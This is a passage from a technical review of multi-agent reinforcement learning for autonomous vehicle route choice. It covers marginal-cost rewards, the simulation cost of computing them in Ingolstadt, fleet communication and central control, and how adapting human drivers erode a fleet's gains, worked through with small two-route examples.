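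## Rewards that charge a vehicle for the delay it causes

Akman and colleagues' fourth reason is that coordination requires a lot of computation as a fleet grows. AVs can coordinate without exchanging messages if each one's reward counts the delay that its route causes to everyone else. But training then requires calculating that delay for every AV on every day. In Ingolstadt, this takes about 414 extra simulations for each simulated day.

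### Marginal cost

The marginal cost of a vehicle is the extra travel time it causes all the others. In the two-route example, the 41st car on route A delays each of the 40 cars already there by 0.2 minutes, so its marginal cost is 8 minutes. Its driver saves only 7.8 minutes by leaving route B.

If tⱼ(a) is the travel time of vehicle j under joint action a, and tⱼ(a₋ᵢ) is its travel time when vehicle i stays at home, the marginal cost of vehicle i is

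mᵢ(a) = Σⱼ≠ᵢ [tⱼ(a) − tⱼ(a₋ᵢ)].

Economists have long proposed tolls of this size. In the AV experiments no money changes hands, and the charge exists only in the reward:

rᵢ(a) = −tᵢ(a) − β mᵢ(a).

The weight β sets how much other people's time counts in an AV's reward. At β = 0, only the AV's own time counts, and at β = 1, a minute of anyone else's time counts as much as a minute of its own.

If a road has a known formula ℓ(x) for the delay when x cars use it, the charge can be calculated without simulation. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, give it as (x − 1)[ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)]. The 41st car on route A delays each of the other 40 by 0.2 minutes, so its charge is 40 × 0.2 = 8 minutes. SUMO has no such formula because its delays come from junctions, traffic lights and individual cars braking.

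### Difference rewards

With β = 1, an AV's own travel time and its marginal cost add up to

tᵢ(a) + mᵢ(a) = T(a) − T(a₋ᵢ),

where T(a) is the total travel time of all vehicles and T(a₋ᵢ) is the total without vehicle i. The second term is the same whichever route vehicle i would have taken. When the AV switches routes, its charged cost therefore changes by exactly as much as the total travel time, and any switch that improves its own reward also lowers the total. This holds in any simulator with repeatable traffic, including one with yield signs, because the derivation assumes nothing about how delays arise.

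MARL researchers call this a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, used an early form to route data packets. They named it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the actual world with one where the agent never existed. In their simulations, the average routing cost per packet was up to 32% higher when every packet took its own shortest path than when packets were routed with this reward.

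Rewarding every AV with the total travel time would create the same incentives as the difference reward, but with the noise of a team reward, which is why Wolpert and Tumer preferred the difference reward. Suppose 40 of the 100 drivers in the example are AVs choosing at random, while the humans keep their equilibrium routes. If one AV takes A instead of B, the total rises by about 11 minutes. The choices of the other 39 AVs make the total vary from day to day with a standard deviation of about 35 minutes, which hides that effect. The difference reward for taking A varies by only about 1.2 minutes.

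### Where the charge moves the equilibrium

The October 2025 preprint of *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* claims that the charge speeds up learning without changing the equilibria. The proof correctly treats the simulation without an AV as independent of that AV's route. It then assumes an "aligned externality", meaning that a route switch that shortens the driver's own trip also reduces everyone else's total travel time.

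Congestion usually works the other way. In the 100-driver example, a driver who moves to the faster route A slows everyone already there. If all 100 drivers are charged with β = 1, the 40th car on A has a charged cost of 18 + 7.8 = 25.8 minutes, which is less than the 26 minutes on B. The 41st would have a charged cost of 26.2 minutes, so it stays on B. The charge reduces the total only because it moves the equilibrium from 80 cars on A to 40, which is the system optimum.

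The claim does hold in the small network with the yield sign, where the short route is best for each AV and for everyone together. The preprint checks all 1,024 joint actions for each weight tested, up to 100, and always finds the same single equilibrium. The shorter version of *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, published in 2026, omits the claim.

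If only 40 of the 100 drivers are AVs and the 60 humans keep their routes, the equilibrium among the AVs depends on the weight as follows:

| Weight β | AVs on A | Minutes on A | Average AV trip | Average human trip | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 2,600 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 24.4 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 2,485 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 23.2 | 24.7 | 23.8 | 2,415 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20.6 | 25.3 | 21.7 | 2,314 |
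| 1 | 0 | 19.6 | 26.0 | 20.9 | 2,293 |

A small charge helps the AVs as well as the humans, because selfish AVs also delay one another. A larger charge takes that gain away from the AVs, but the total keeps falling up to β = 1. If β were 1 but the AVs counted only the delay to other AVs, 16 of them would take A, as in the collaborative fleet described earlier.

### One extra simulation per vehicle per day

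In their October 2026 study of Ingolstadt and Provins, Psarou and colleagues train the AVs like this on each simulated day:

1. The human drivers draw their routes from fixed probabilities, and the AVs choose theirs from their current policies.
2. SUMO simulates the day and records every travel time.
3. For each AV, SUMO simulates the day again without that AV, while all other vehicles keep their routes and departure times.
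4. The software adds up how much sooner or later the others arrive, which gives the AV's marginal cost and its reward.
5. Every AV updates its policy.

With about 414 AVs and 10,000 training days, step 3 requires 4.14 million extra simulations. URB's simplest Ingolstadt run took 31 seconds per training day. At that speed, the extra simulations would take one processor about four years, while the 10,000 main simulations would take less than four days. The extra simulations do not depend on one another, so many processors can share them.

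Doubling a fleet of AVs doubles the number of extra simulations needed each day. Each simulation may also take longer if the additional AVs add traffic, but not much longer if they only replace human drivers.

### Results on three networks

The preprint limits the charge by passing each driver's delay, in seconds, through the hyperbolic tangent, a function that never exceeds 1. A delay of 1.2 seconds counts as 0.83 and a delay of 21 seconds as 1, so an AV's charge is larger for delaying two drivers by 1.2 seconds each than for delaying one driver by 21 seconds. The charge depends more on how many drivers an AV delays than on how long it delays them, and its link to total travel time is no longer exact.

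The charge worked well on the two-route network. With all three algorithms, and in both repeatable and random traffic, average trip times fell below 60 seconds for the ten AVs and to about 51 or 52 seconds for the humans. Charging an AV for the delay to all drivers or only to other AVs made little difference.

UCB and MAPPO came close to the best joint action after about 100 days, while independent Q-learning needed about 400. These runs used a weight of 200, so an AV's penalty for noticeably delaying a single driver was more than three times its own travel time of about a minute. A weight this large is harmless here only because everyone's best route is the same. In the 100-driver example, if delays were measured in minutes without a cap and every driver were penalized for the delay they cause, the same weight would leave only one car on route A.

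The charge probably helps because it makes the short route attractive even while other AVs are still exploring. An AV on the longer route has priority at the junction and delays the cars that must yield. With a selfish reward, this delay does not affect what the AV learns.

The benefit nearly vanished in the real street network of Saint-Arnoult. Ten of 111 drivers became AVs, which trained with UCB for 300 days and then drove for ten test days. Charging them for the delay they caused all drivers reduced total travel time from 27,493.9 to 27,488.8 seconds. This gain of about five seconds, or 0.05 seconds per driver, is smaller than the standard deviation of 15.6 seconds with selfish AVs, so the experiment does not show that the charge made traffic faster.

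The ten AVs' total travel time fell by 7.2 seconds, with standard deviations of 2.6 and 3.4. Six of them had shorter trips, but one saved 7.1 seconds, almost as much as the group's net gain. The other 101 drivers lost about two seconds in total. When the charge covered only the delay to other AVs, four of the ten had shorter trips and the total travel time for all drivers rose by 0.9 seconds.

The weight was 0.3 in these runs, so an AV that delayed another driver by a minute lost at most 0.3 seconds of reward. With such a small penalty, only ten AVs and so little training, the experiment was very unlikely to show a large effect.

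**Ingolstadt.** The October 2026 study drops the hyperbolic tangent and counts the full delay. With β = 0.1, Psarou and colleagues report these changes from the human baseline, as means and standard deviations over three replications:

| | Selfish AVs | Charged AVs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trips | 1.66% longer (± 0.19) | 1.06% longer (± 0.17) | 0.60 points better |
| AV trips | 3.74% shorter (± 0.75) | 3.79% shorter (± 0.71) | 0.05 points better |
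| All trips | 0.50% shorter (± 0.41) | 0.88% shorter (± 0.39) | 0.38 points better |

The gain for human drivers, about a second and a half on a four-minute trip, is more than three times either standard deviation, so it is probably real. The gain for all drivers is about one standard deviation, and nearly all of it comes from the humans.

Psarou and colleagues also write that the AVs are better off when they act socially. A difference of 0.05 points with standard deviations above 0.7 is too small to support this. The figures are more consistent with a charge that leaves the AVs no worse off on average, which would still be a useful result. Comparing the two rewards within each replication could settle the question, since differences between replications may account for much of the spread.

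### Why larger weights made traffic slower

When Psarou and colleagues raised the weight β from 0.1 to 0.2 in Ingolstadt, human drivers gained another 0.1 points, but the AVs lost 1.3 points and the system as a whole lost 0.5, making the overall result slightly worse than with selfish AVs. Performance was also poor with β at 0.5 in Ingolstadt and at 1 in Provins.

Theory predicts the opposite for a congestion game. When an AV switches routes, its own travel time changes by the same amount as Rosenthal's potential Φ, and its charged cost at β = 1 changes by the same amount as the total travel time T. For β between 0 and 1, the AVs' choices therefore lower the mixture (1 − β)Φ + βT. As β rises towards 1, the total travel time at the minimum of this mixture cannot increase.

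Simulated streets only approximate congestion games, so this prediction may fail for weights such as 0.2 and 0.5. But at β = 1, the link between an AV's reward and the total holds for any kind of street, so the poor result in Provins is the most surprising. Psarou and colleagues did not test for a cause, so the explanations below are conjecture.

The charge can be noisy because it adds up small changes in more than a thousand trips. Suppose that removing one AV shifts each of the other 1,034 trips in Ingolstadt by a random five seconds or so, perhaps because different cars get through a green light. The sum would have a standard deviation of about 160 seconds. A weight of 0.1 would add 16 seconds of noise to the reward, and a weight of 0.5 would add 80. Selfish AVs in Ingolstadt saved only about nine seconds a trip, so noise on this scale could easily hide which route is best. Researchers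 could test this by repeating each extra simulation with several random seeds and averaging the results.

The charge may make drivers overreact, because it makes the reward for a route more sensitive to the number of cars on it. If all 100 drivers in the example learn by the exponential rule described earlier, they settle only when the learning rate is below 0.625. With β = 1, this limit falls to about 0.21. REINFORCE also changes its policies in proportion to the reward, so larger charges can produce larger steps. Training with smaller steps at the higher weights would test this explanation.

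The AVs may settle in a poor local optimum, a state that no single vehicle can improve but several could improve together. Paccagnan and colleagues show that when each vehicle is an indivisible unit of traffic, the best equilibrium under a marginal-cost toll is always optimal, but the worst can be very bad. If delays rise linearly with traffic, total delay in the worst equilibrium can be three times the optimum with the toll, compared with 2.5 times without it.

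The smallest example has two drivers, and each road takes as many minutes as it has cars. Each driver can take their own direct road or a detour over two other roads and the other driver's direct road. If both drive direct, each needs one minute. If both take the detour, each needs three. A driver who alone switches back to the direct road shares it with the other car, so the trip takes two minutes and delays the other driver by one. Charging the driver for that delay brings the total to three minutes, the same as for the detour, so neither driver has a reason to switch.

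But neither driver has a reason to stay. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026) proves that in worst-case equilibria generally, every driver is indifferent between their equilibrium route and their route in the optimum. AVs that explore would soon drift away from such a state. In the example, once one driver has returned to the direct road, the other can cut the total from six minutes to two by doing the same. Milder local optima can be stable, so this explanation remains possible, but the figure of three times the optimum has little relevance to a fleet that keeps exploring.

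### Charging only some of the fleet

To reduce the number of simulations, Psarou and colleagues also tried charging only the AVs with the largest effect on traffic. They first simulated 800,000 joint actions in Ingolstadt. For each vehicle, they averaged total travel time separately over the days it took each of its four routes, and used the standard deviation of the four averages as its impact score. The AVs with the highest scores received the charge with β = 0.1, and the others stayed selfish.

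| AVs that pay | Extra simulations in training | Human trips longer by | Paying AVs' trips shorter by | Selfish AVs' trips shorter by | All trips shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.66% | – | 3.74% | 0.50% |
| All | 4.14 million | 1.06% | 3.79% | – | 0.88% |
| Top 50% | 2.07 million | 1.17% | 3.51% | 4.05% | 0.81% |
| Top 40% | 1.66 million | 1.25% | 3.30% | 4.10% | 0.76% |
| Top 10% | 0.42 million | 1.50% | −0.18% | 4.21% | 0.61% |
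| Random 10% | 0.42 million | 1.60% | 3.45% | 3.78% | 0.54% |

The standard deviations are about 0.2 points for human trips, 0.7 for AV trips and 0.4 for all trips. Charging the top 40% kept about two thirds of the benefit for human drivers. This took 2.46 million extra runs, including the 800,000 simulations for the ranking, or 59% of the full number.

The ranking may not save many simulations. Charging the top 10% produced 27% of the full benefit for humans and needed 29% of the simulations, including those for the ranking. Charging a random 10% produced 10% of the benefit with 10% of the simulations. The benefit per simulation was about the same, and the 0.1-point gap between the two groups is smaller than the standard deviations. The ranking would be more useful if researchers could reuse it for many experiments on the same network.

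The charged AVs can end up worse off than the selfish ones. In the run that charged the top 10%, their trips were 0.18% longer than before the switch, while the selfish AVs' trips were 4.21% shorter. The charge may not explain the whole gap, because the highest-scoring AVs make different trips from the rest and might have gained less anyway. In the random group, where such differences should mostly cancel out, the gap was only 0.33 percentage points, well within the standard deviation. A fairer test would compare the same high-impact AVs with and without the charge.

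Mixing selfish AVs with AVs penalized for the delay they cause can even increase total travel time, because the selfish ones also learn and may fill the space that the others leave. Suppose ten penalized and ten selfish AVs can all use a narrow road, where the trip takes two minutes for every car on it. The penalized AVs' only alternative takes 37 minutes, and the selfish AVs' takes 21.

Before the charge, the ten AVs that will pay it use the narrow road for 20 minutes each, and the ten selfish AVs take their own road for 21 minutes each, for a total of 410 minutes. With β = 1, the charge adds 18 minutes to a paying AV's 20 on the narrow road, making 38, so one paying AV leaves for the 37-minute road. If nobody else reacted, the total would fall to 409 minutes. But a selfish AV can now save a minute by taking the vacant place on the narrow road, which makes the next paying AV leave. This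 repeats until all ten paying AVs are on the 37-minute road and the total is 570 minutes.

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, calculated how much harm this can do in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. If delay rises linearly with traffic, total delay can be up to 50% higher than with only selfish drivers. The worst case occurs when half the traffic is charged. The selective runs in Ingolstadt showed no such harm, though the selfish AVs there could react.

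*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves that charging more of the drivers for the delay they cause never raises total travel time in a series-parallel network, provided every driver can use every route. The 100-driver example meets this condition, but a city where drivers have different origins and destinations does not.

Even where the charge helps everyone on average, each owner has a reason to switch it off. With β = 0.1 in the 100-driver example, 16 of the 40 AVs take route B for 26 minutes while route A takes 24.4. If one of those 16 AVs had its charge switched off by its owner, it would move to A and arrive 1.4 minutes sooner.

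## Sharing information and control across a fleet

Penalizing each AV for the delay it causes can coordinate a fleet without any messages, but it takes hundreds of extra simulations per training day in Ingolstadt. AVs can also coordinate by exchanging information or by letting one controller choose every route. Both alternatives require someone to collect the data, deliver it in time, and persuade passengers and companies to provide it.

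### From no messages to one controller

In most of the Kraków experiments, AVs exchange no messages on the day of the trip. The simulator supplies each AV's observation, but on real streets, road sensors or the cars themselves would have to report the number of earlier cars on each route. Algorithms such as MAPPO also pool data during training, so real vehicles would have to upload their observations, routes and travel times after each trip. A late upload would only delay learning, and a lost one would remove a single day's data from one vehicle.

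Santos and Bazzan (2020) let vehicles exchange travel times through roadside infrastructure. Each vehicle reports its times for the stretches of road it has just driven and receives other vehicles' times for stretches near its current position. It can then change its route mid-trip, but the infrastructure does not impose one. If each of the 414 AVs in Ingolstadt crossed 20 stretches of road per trip, the fleet would send 8,280 reports a day, each containing only a few numbers. A late report can do more harm than a missed one, because it may send drivers to a road that has since filled up, while a driver who misses a report can fall back on experience.

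The third arrangement is a centrally coordinated fleet. *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) considers such a fleet replacing, for example, 10% of human drivers. Each AV could send its origin, destination and departure time before setting off, and the controller would reply with a route. Choosing among four routes takes two bits, so the instructions for 414 AVs fit into 828 bits, but finding good routes for the fleet is much harder than sending them.

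When some AVs don't receive their instructions, the AVs that do are also affected. In the 100-driver example with 40 AVs, the fleet's average trip is shortest when 16 AVs take route A and 24 take B. If eight of those 24 miss their instructions and take A out of habit, the trip on A lengthens from 22.8 to 24.4 minutes, and total travel time for all drivers rises from 2,395 to 2,485 minutes. If the controller fails, all 40 AVs lose their instructions at once.

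### What free communication would solve

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the model of a team whose members each see part of the situation. They assumed a shared reward and messages that arrive instantly and without errors. They proved that if sending messages also doesn't reduce the reward, no policy is better than having every agent report everything it observes. This includes policies in which agents withhold observations or lie, because an agent that receives full reports can work out what it would have heard under such a policy and act the same way.

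A team that shares everything can plan like a single agent that receives all the observations and chooses all the actions. Planning for a team is NEXP-complete in general, with or without messages. If sending messages carries no penalty, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory. If the combined observations also reveal the full state, the problem becomes P-complete and can be solved in polynomial time.

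But the single agent still has to choose from the full set of joint actions. "Polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the problem's description, which lists a reward for every joint action in every state. For the 414 AVs in Ingolstadt, that list has about 10²⁴⁹ entries per state. Free communication with one controller removes the conflict among learning AVs, because only one learner remains, but it does not shorten this list.

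The result also depends on messages carrying no penalty. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, showed that if each message carries a penalty, deciding when to send one makes the planning problem as hard in the worst case as it is without communication. They mention bandwidth, computation and the risk of revealing information to competitors as sources of this penalty.

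Selfish AVs do not share a reward, so they may gain from false reports. Suppose 80 of the 100 drivers are on route A, where the trip takes 26 minutes. One of them falsely reports a crash on A, and ten others switch to B. The trip on A now takes 24 minutes, so the liar saves two minutes. Total travel time also falls, from 2,600 to 2,460 minutes, because the equilibrium puts too many cars on A. But drivers who discover the lie may ignore the next genuine warning. Bazzan's overview of her own research, *Improving Urban Mobility* (2022), describes experiments in which some vehicles spread false information to keep others off their routes.

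### Drivers who share travel times

Honest reports can speed up learning. In one experiment that Bazzan summarises, vehicles report their travel time on each stretch to the road infrastructure. In another, drivers report their travel times to an app, which shares them. In both, communication helped drivers learn more quickly which routes to choose. Gobbi, dos Santos and Bazzan (2024), in *Comparing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for a Trip Building Task*, simulated hundreds of drivers learning at once and found that information from beyond a driver's immediate surroundings reduced travel time and carbon monoxide emissions.

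Sharing information speeds up learning because an AV can find out about a route without driving it. In the earlier example, an AV that rarely tried route A needed about 40 days to discover that the road had cleared. If other drivers reported the travel time on A every day, the AV would need two days.

But drivers who learn faster may still not settle on a route. With shared reports, every driver knows yesterday's travel time on both routes, the same information that made all 100 drivers switch back and forth together. Shared reports would therefore work better if each driver responded to them cautiously.

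### Messages that agents learn to write

Santos and Bazzan decided in advance what vehicles would report. In other MARL methods, the agents learn what to send. The sender's neural network produces a list of numbers, which the receiver's network takes as an additional input. During training, the algorithm traces the receiver's errors back through the message and adjusts the sender's network to make future messages more useful. The receiver has to keep relearning how to interpret the messages until the sender's way of encoding information stabilizes.

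Bandwidth limits how long these messages can be and how often agents can send them. Suppose each of 414 AVs broadcasts 32 numbers of four bytes each. One broadcast per trip totals about 53 kilobytes across the fleet, which is negligible. Ten broadcasts per second would require 4.2 megabits per second, before overhead, if all the AVs shared a radio channel. Bandwidth would therefore matter much more for AVs that keep changing routes on the way than for those that choose once before departure. Psarou and colleagues mention methods in which agents give each other advice within a fixed budget, but the tests involved only three agents.

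Arasteh, SheikhGarGar and Papagelis (2022), in *Network-aware Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the Vehicle Navigation Problem*, tested learned communication between junctions. A vehicle approaching a junction sends its destination to a learning agent there, which replies with the next road to take. Each agent knows which of its outgoing roads are congested, and the agents jointly learn how to combine this information with data from neighbouring junctions. The average trip times in seconds were:

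| Traffic information used | Downtown Toronto | 5-by-6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| The junction's own roads | 477.6 | 143.7 |
| Also junctions one step away | 476.4 | 138.4 |
| Also junctions two steps away | 479.3 | 145.4 |

Information from one step away shortened trips by nearly 4% on the grid but made almost no difference in Toronto. Adding a second step made trips slightly longer in both networks. Arasteh and colleagues suggest that the larger neural network was harder to train. The results are averages over five test episodes, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

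Learning to communicate is probably less important for route choice than for benchmarks such as Speaker-Listener and Hanabi, because a designer already knows that travel times, car counts and planned routes are useful to share. Goldman and Zilberstein also proved that sending plain observations is at least as good as using any other language, if every message carries the same penalty and the agents' combined observations reveal the full state.

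### When shared information crowds a road

Suppose 20 of the 40 AVs in the 100-driver example are on route A along with 48 humans. The trip on A takes 23.6 minutes, compared with 26 on B. If the 20 AVs on B all receive this information and switch, A has 88 cars and takes 27.6 minutes. Each AV that switched expected to save 2.4 minutes, but its trip takes 1.6 minutes longer than it did on B.

Only 12 of those AVs should have switched. The problem is that many vehicles respond to the same information at once without knowing how the others will respond. The AVs could reach the right number by deciding one after another, with each announcing its choice before the next decides. If each instead switched with a probability of 0.6, the process would be faster but would produce the right number only on average.

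*Three Pillars Towards Next-Generation Routing System* (2024) attributes this kind of congestion to routing services that ignore the effect of their own recommendations. It proposes predicting future traffic from the routes already assigned to vehicles. A navigation service would then include the first 12 AVs it sent to A in its traffic prediction before advising the 13th.

Experiments by Arasteh and colleagues show that current traffic information can shorten trips in one network and lengthen them in another. They compared vehicles that plan the fastest route once, at departure, with vehicles that replan at every junction. Replanning cut the average trip from 551.7 to 475.6 seconds in Toronto but lengthened it from 173.4 to 205.1 seconds on the grid. They attribute the longer trips to vehicles all crowding onto the same fastest route, which is a bigger problem where roads have few lanes.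 The method also ignores waiting times at traffic lights.

Withholding information can reduce travel times. *Optimal dynamic information provision in traffic routing* (2020) models a safe road and a risky one whose congestion changes unpredictably. Some drivers have to try the risky road to find out how congested it is. If a planner tells everyone what these drivers found, the others also take the better road and crowd it, so exploring becomes less worthwhile. The paper proves that, for some initial beliefs about the risky road, sharing the information only among the explorers gives lower average travel times than telling everyone.

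### Centralised training on two routes

In their February 2025 text, Psarou and colleagues also report centralised runs on the two-route network with the yield sign. They conclude that centralisation sometimes speeds up convergence, but the improvement was only a few days. They do not say what information the AVs share in these runs. The centralised runs also used a tenfold higher learning rate, which could explain the faster convergence on its own.

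Trips took longer with centralised training. In runs that began with everyone on the short route, they averaged 75.2 seconds, compared with 57.4 for ordinary IPPO, 54.0 for MAPPO and 53.1 for the original human drivers. Even if everyone took the longer route, the average would be only 65.9 seconds, so the AVs probably kept splitting between the two routes. The high learning rate may be responsible here too, since large steps can quickly bring a policy close to the right choice and then overshoot it.

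For runs that began with everyone on the longer route, the published average is 39.5 seconds. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the lowest possible average is about 53.1. All six figures for these runs are exactly 0.6 times the corresponding figures for ordinary IPPO, where the average trip took 65.9 seconds. A likely explanation is that someone added up three runs and divided by five, the number of runs given in the appendix. If so, the correct average is 65.9 seconds, and centralisation made no difference.

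A controller that chose all ten routes could try each of the 1,024 joint actions seven times within the 8,000 training days. The centralised runs are therefore weak evidence of how well a single controller could perform.

Psarou and colleagues no longer mention centralisation in their 2026 abstract, and Psarou does not report these runs in her summary of the research.

### Private trips and rival fleets

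Psarou and colleagues (2025) objected to centralisation mainly on privacy grounds, because AVs would have to reveal where their passengers start and end their trips. Removing names would offer little protection. In Provins, at least 511 of the 523 simulated drivers have an origin-destination pair that no other driver shares, so anyone who knew where one of these drivers lived and worked could identify their trip.

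Sending less detail protects passengers' privacy but makes planning harder. If a vehicle reports only the neighbourhood of its destination, the controller might choose a poor route for the last few streets. Travel-time reports omit the destination, but a series of them from the same vehicle reveals its route. *Multiagent System for Dynamic Multicriteria Traffic Routing in Urban Environments* (Kurbanov, Kubíková and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that does much of the route planning inside the vehicles, so they have to share less sensitive data.

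Companies may also refuse to share data with competitors. Traffic would then change for each company's controller as the other controllers learned, much as it does for individual AVs, but with a few learners instead of hundreds.

Sharing data would not remove the conflict between companies. Suppose k companies divide the 40 AVs in the 100-driver example equally, each minimizes the total travel time of its own fleet, and all of them know the traffic perfectly. If company i puts aᵢ AVs on route A, it saves

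aᵢ(32 − a₁ − … − aₖ)/5

minutes compared with sending its whole fleet along B. When no company can improve its result by changing only its own routes, the number of AVs on A is about 32k/(k + 1). One company would put 16 there, two would put about 21, and four about 26. With two companies, the total travel time for all drivers is about 2,450 minutes, compared with 2,395 for one company and 2,600 for selfish AVs. To do as well as a single fleet, the companies would have to agree on a common goal.

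### Planning routes without MARL

A fleet can also coordinate without learning its routes by trial and error. Kurbanov and colleagues divide a city into areas, each with its own planning agent. These agents use machine learning to predict traffic, but they find routes with a search algorithm. It works like this:

1. A departing vehicle's request goes to the agent for the area where the trip starts.
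2. If the destination is in another area, the agent plans partial routes to its border and passes them to a neighbour, along with a token listing the areas already searched.
3. The next agent extends the routes, and this continues until they reach the destination.
4. The first agent chooses one of the complete routes, and the agents along it record the vehicle's plan.
5. Every 20 seconds, the agents receive new vehicle positions. Every 60 seconds, they check for expected traffic jams and can send some vehicles another way.

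The planning agents need five types of message, and only one agent at a time can hold the token for a vehicle. The published procedure has no time limit for replies, so a lost message could leave an agent waiting indefinitely.

They tested the system on a SUMO simulation of Ingolstadt with 28,200 vehicles over four morning hours:

| Method | Average trip in seconds |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 927.6 |
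| One planning agent | 657.1 |
| Two planning agents | 660.9 |
| Three planning agents | 627.8 |
| Rival centralised method | 865.9 |

Kurbanov and colleagues present their system as better than a centralised alternative, but a single planning agent for the whole city achieved 90% of the improvement. Most of the difference between the two methods is probably because their system plans every route at departure, while the alternative reroutes vehicles only when it expects congestion. On a smaller grid, one agent did better than two or three.

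Dividing the city made planning faster. One agent needed an average of 4.25 seconds per route, or about 33 hours for all 28,200 vehicles. With three agents, searching one area took 0.31 seconds. Even if every trip needed four such searches, the agents could plan all the routes in a little over three hours if they shared the work evenly, which is fast enough to keep up with four hours of traffic.

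The 32% reduction in travel time is not directly comparable with the gains of less than 1% for the MARL fleets in Ingolstadt. In those experiments, the human drivers have already learned good routes, and trips take only about four minutes. Without guidance, trips in Kurbanov and colleagues' simulation take more than 15 minutes, which leaves much more room for improvement.

Planning each vehicle in turn may not lead to the system optimum either. If each driver in the two-route example took the fastest remaining option in turn, the result would be the user equilibrium. Kurbanov and colleagues also assume that every vehicle takes part. In mixed traffic, the planning agents would have less information. If only 40% of vehicles took part, the agents would have to predict the routes of the other 60%.

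## Human drivers who adapt to the autonomous vehicles

When AVs free up a road or crowd it, human drivers who notice may switch routes, which changes the travel times the AVs learned from. In the RouteRL paper, Akman and colleagues give this as their last reason why route choice is hard. How much this adaptation matters depends on how people learn about roads and what it takes to make them change a habit.

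### Models of a commuter

Most simulated commuters remember travel times and choose between them. After each trip, the driver updates the expected time T of the chosen route from the actual time t, by the same calculation as in Q-learning:

T ← (1 − α)T + αt.

Researchers often name this rule after Gawron. With α = 0.2, a slow trip makes up a fifth of the new estimate, and its share falls to about a tenth after three more trips on the same route. In the "experience only" version, which Jamróz and colleagues use, drivers update their estimate only for the route they took. In the "full information" version, they update their estimates for every route every day, as a good traffic app would allow.

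Random utility theory describes the choice. Each route has a utility U = −T + ε, where the random term ε covers taste, mood and misjudgement, and the driver takes the route with the highest utility. If the random terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the probability of choosing route A is given by the logit formula

P(A) = exp(−θT_A) / [exp(−θT_A) + exp(−θT_B)].

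Drivers with a larger θ pick the faster route more reliably. In their study of Csömör, Akman and colleagues gave each driver a θ between 0.2 and 0.8. If times are in minutes and route A is two minutes faster, a driver with θ = 0.2 takes A on 60% of days and a driver with θ = 0.8 takes it on 83%.

In the 100-driver example, logit drivers settle at about 65 cars on route A if θ is 0.2 and about 74 if it is 0.8, compared with 80 at the user equilibrium. Daganzo and Sheffi called such a state a stochastic user equilibrium, in which no driver believes that another route would be better. The drivers' mistakes reduce total travel time here because they keep some cars off route A, which is crowded. With θ = 0.2, the total is about 2,400 minutes, compared with 2,600 at the user equilibrium.

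Bounded rationality means choosing with limited information, memory and effort, and so settling for a good enough option instead of the best one. One way to model it is with an indifference band, where a driver switches routes only to save more than δ minutes. With a band of two minutes, every state from 70 to 90 cars on route A is stable. Route A takes 24 minutes with 70 cars and 28 with 90, so nobody can save more than two minutes by switching. Total travel time ranges from 2,460 to 2,780 minutes across these states, and which one the drivers reach depends on how they were initially split between the routes.

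### Evidence from real drivers

In *Commuters Route Choice Behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 people choose 200 times between a main road and a side road, and paid them more for shorter trips. At equilibrium, 12 would take the main road and six the side road. The average number on each road was very close to this, but the numbers kept fluctuating until the end. Participants who changed roads more often tended to earn less. Some left a road after a bad trip, while others stayed, perhaps because they expected everyone else to leave. The fluctuations were smaller when participants saw the travel times on both roads.

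Field evidence comes from Minneapolis, where the I-35W bridge collapsed in 2007 and its replacement opened a year later. Di, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Indifference Bands for Boundedly Rational Route Switching*, note that the new bridge attracted less traffic than the old one, even though it would have saved many people substantial time. They explained this with an indifference band, whose width they estimated from GPS records of commuters' trips.

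*Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* (Brown and Das, 2026) summarises earlier research on giving drivers traffic information. It reports that drivers often change routes in ways that cancel a predicted improvement, and that many ignore the information out of habit or bias. A fleet would face changing human behaviour if the first tendency dominated, and fairly stable behaviour if the second did. None of this evidence comes from streets shared with a large coordinated fleet, so it does not show which tendency would dominate there.

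### When humans take the space that AVs leave

Suppose AVs replace 40 of the 100 drivers, 32 from route A and 8 from B, and all 40 take B. As with the altruistic AVs described earlier, total travel time falls from 2,600 to 2,292.8 minutes. But the 12 humans still on B take 26 minutes, while drivers on A take 19.6. Once those 12 move to A, it has 60 cars and takes 22 minutes, and the total rises to 2,360. The humans' reaction cancels 67 of the 307 minutes that the AVs saved.

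The loss depends on the human model. This table gives total minutes for the same 40 AVs, ignoring random day-to-day variation:

| Human drivers | Before the AVs | AVs on B, humans fixed | After humans react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the faster route | 2,600 | 2,293 | 2,360 |
| Five-minute indifference band | 2,600 | 2,293 | 2,319 |
| Logit, θ = 0.8 | 2,506 | 2,283 | 2,346 |
| Logit, θ = 0.2 | 2,403 | 2,280 | 2,291 |

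The drivers with a band start from the user equilibrium. A two-minute band would make no difference, because each of the 12 human drivers saves at least four minutes by switching routes. With a five-minute band, only six switch.

Human adaptation can cancel a small fleet's entire effect on total travel time. If there are 20 AVs and all take B, the 80 humans fill route A until it takes 26 minutes again, and the total returns to 2,600 minutes. If humans always take the faster route, the total starts to fall only when the fleet exceeds 20 vehicles, and it reaches the optimum at 60. A simulation in which humans' route choices are fixed would show a benefit from the first AV.

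### Altruistic vehicles at equilibrium

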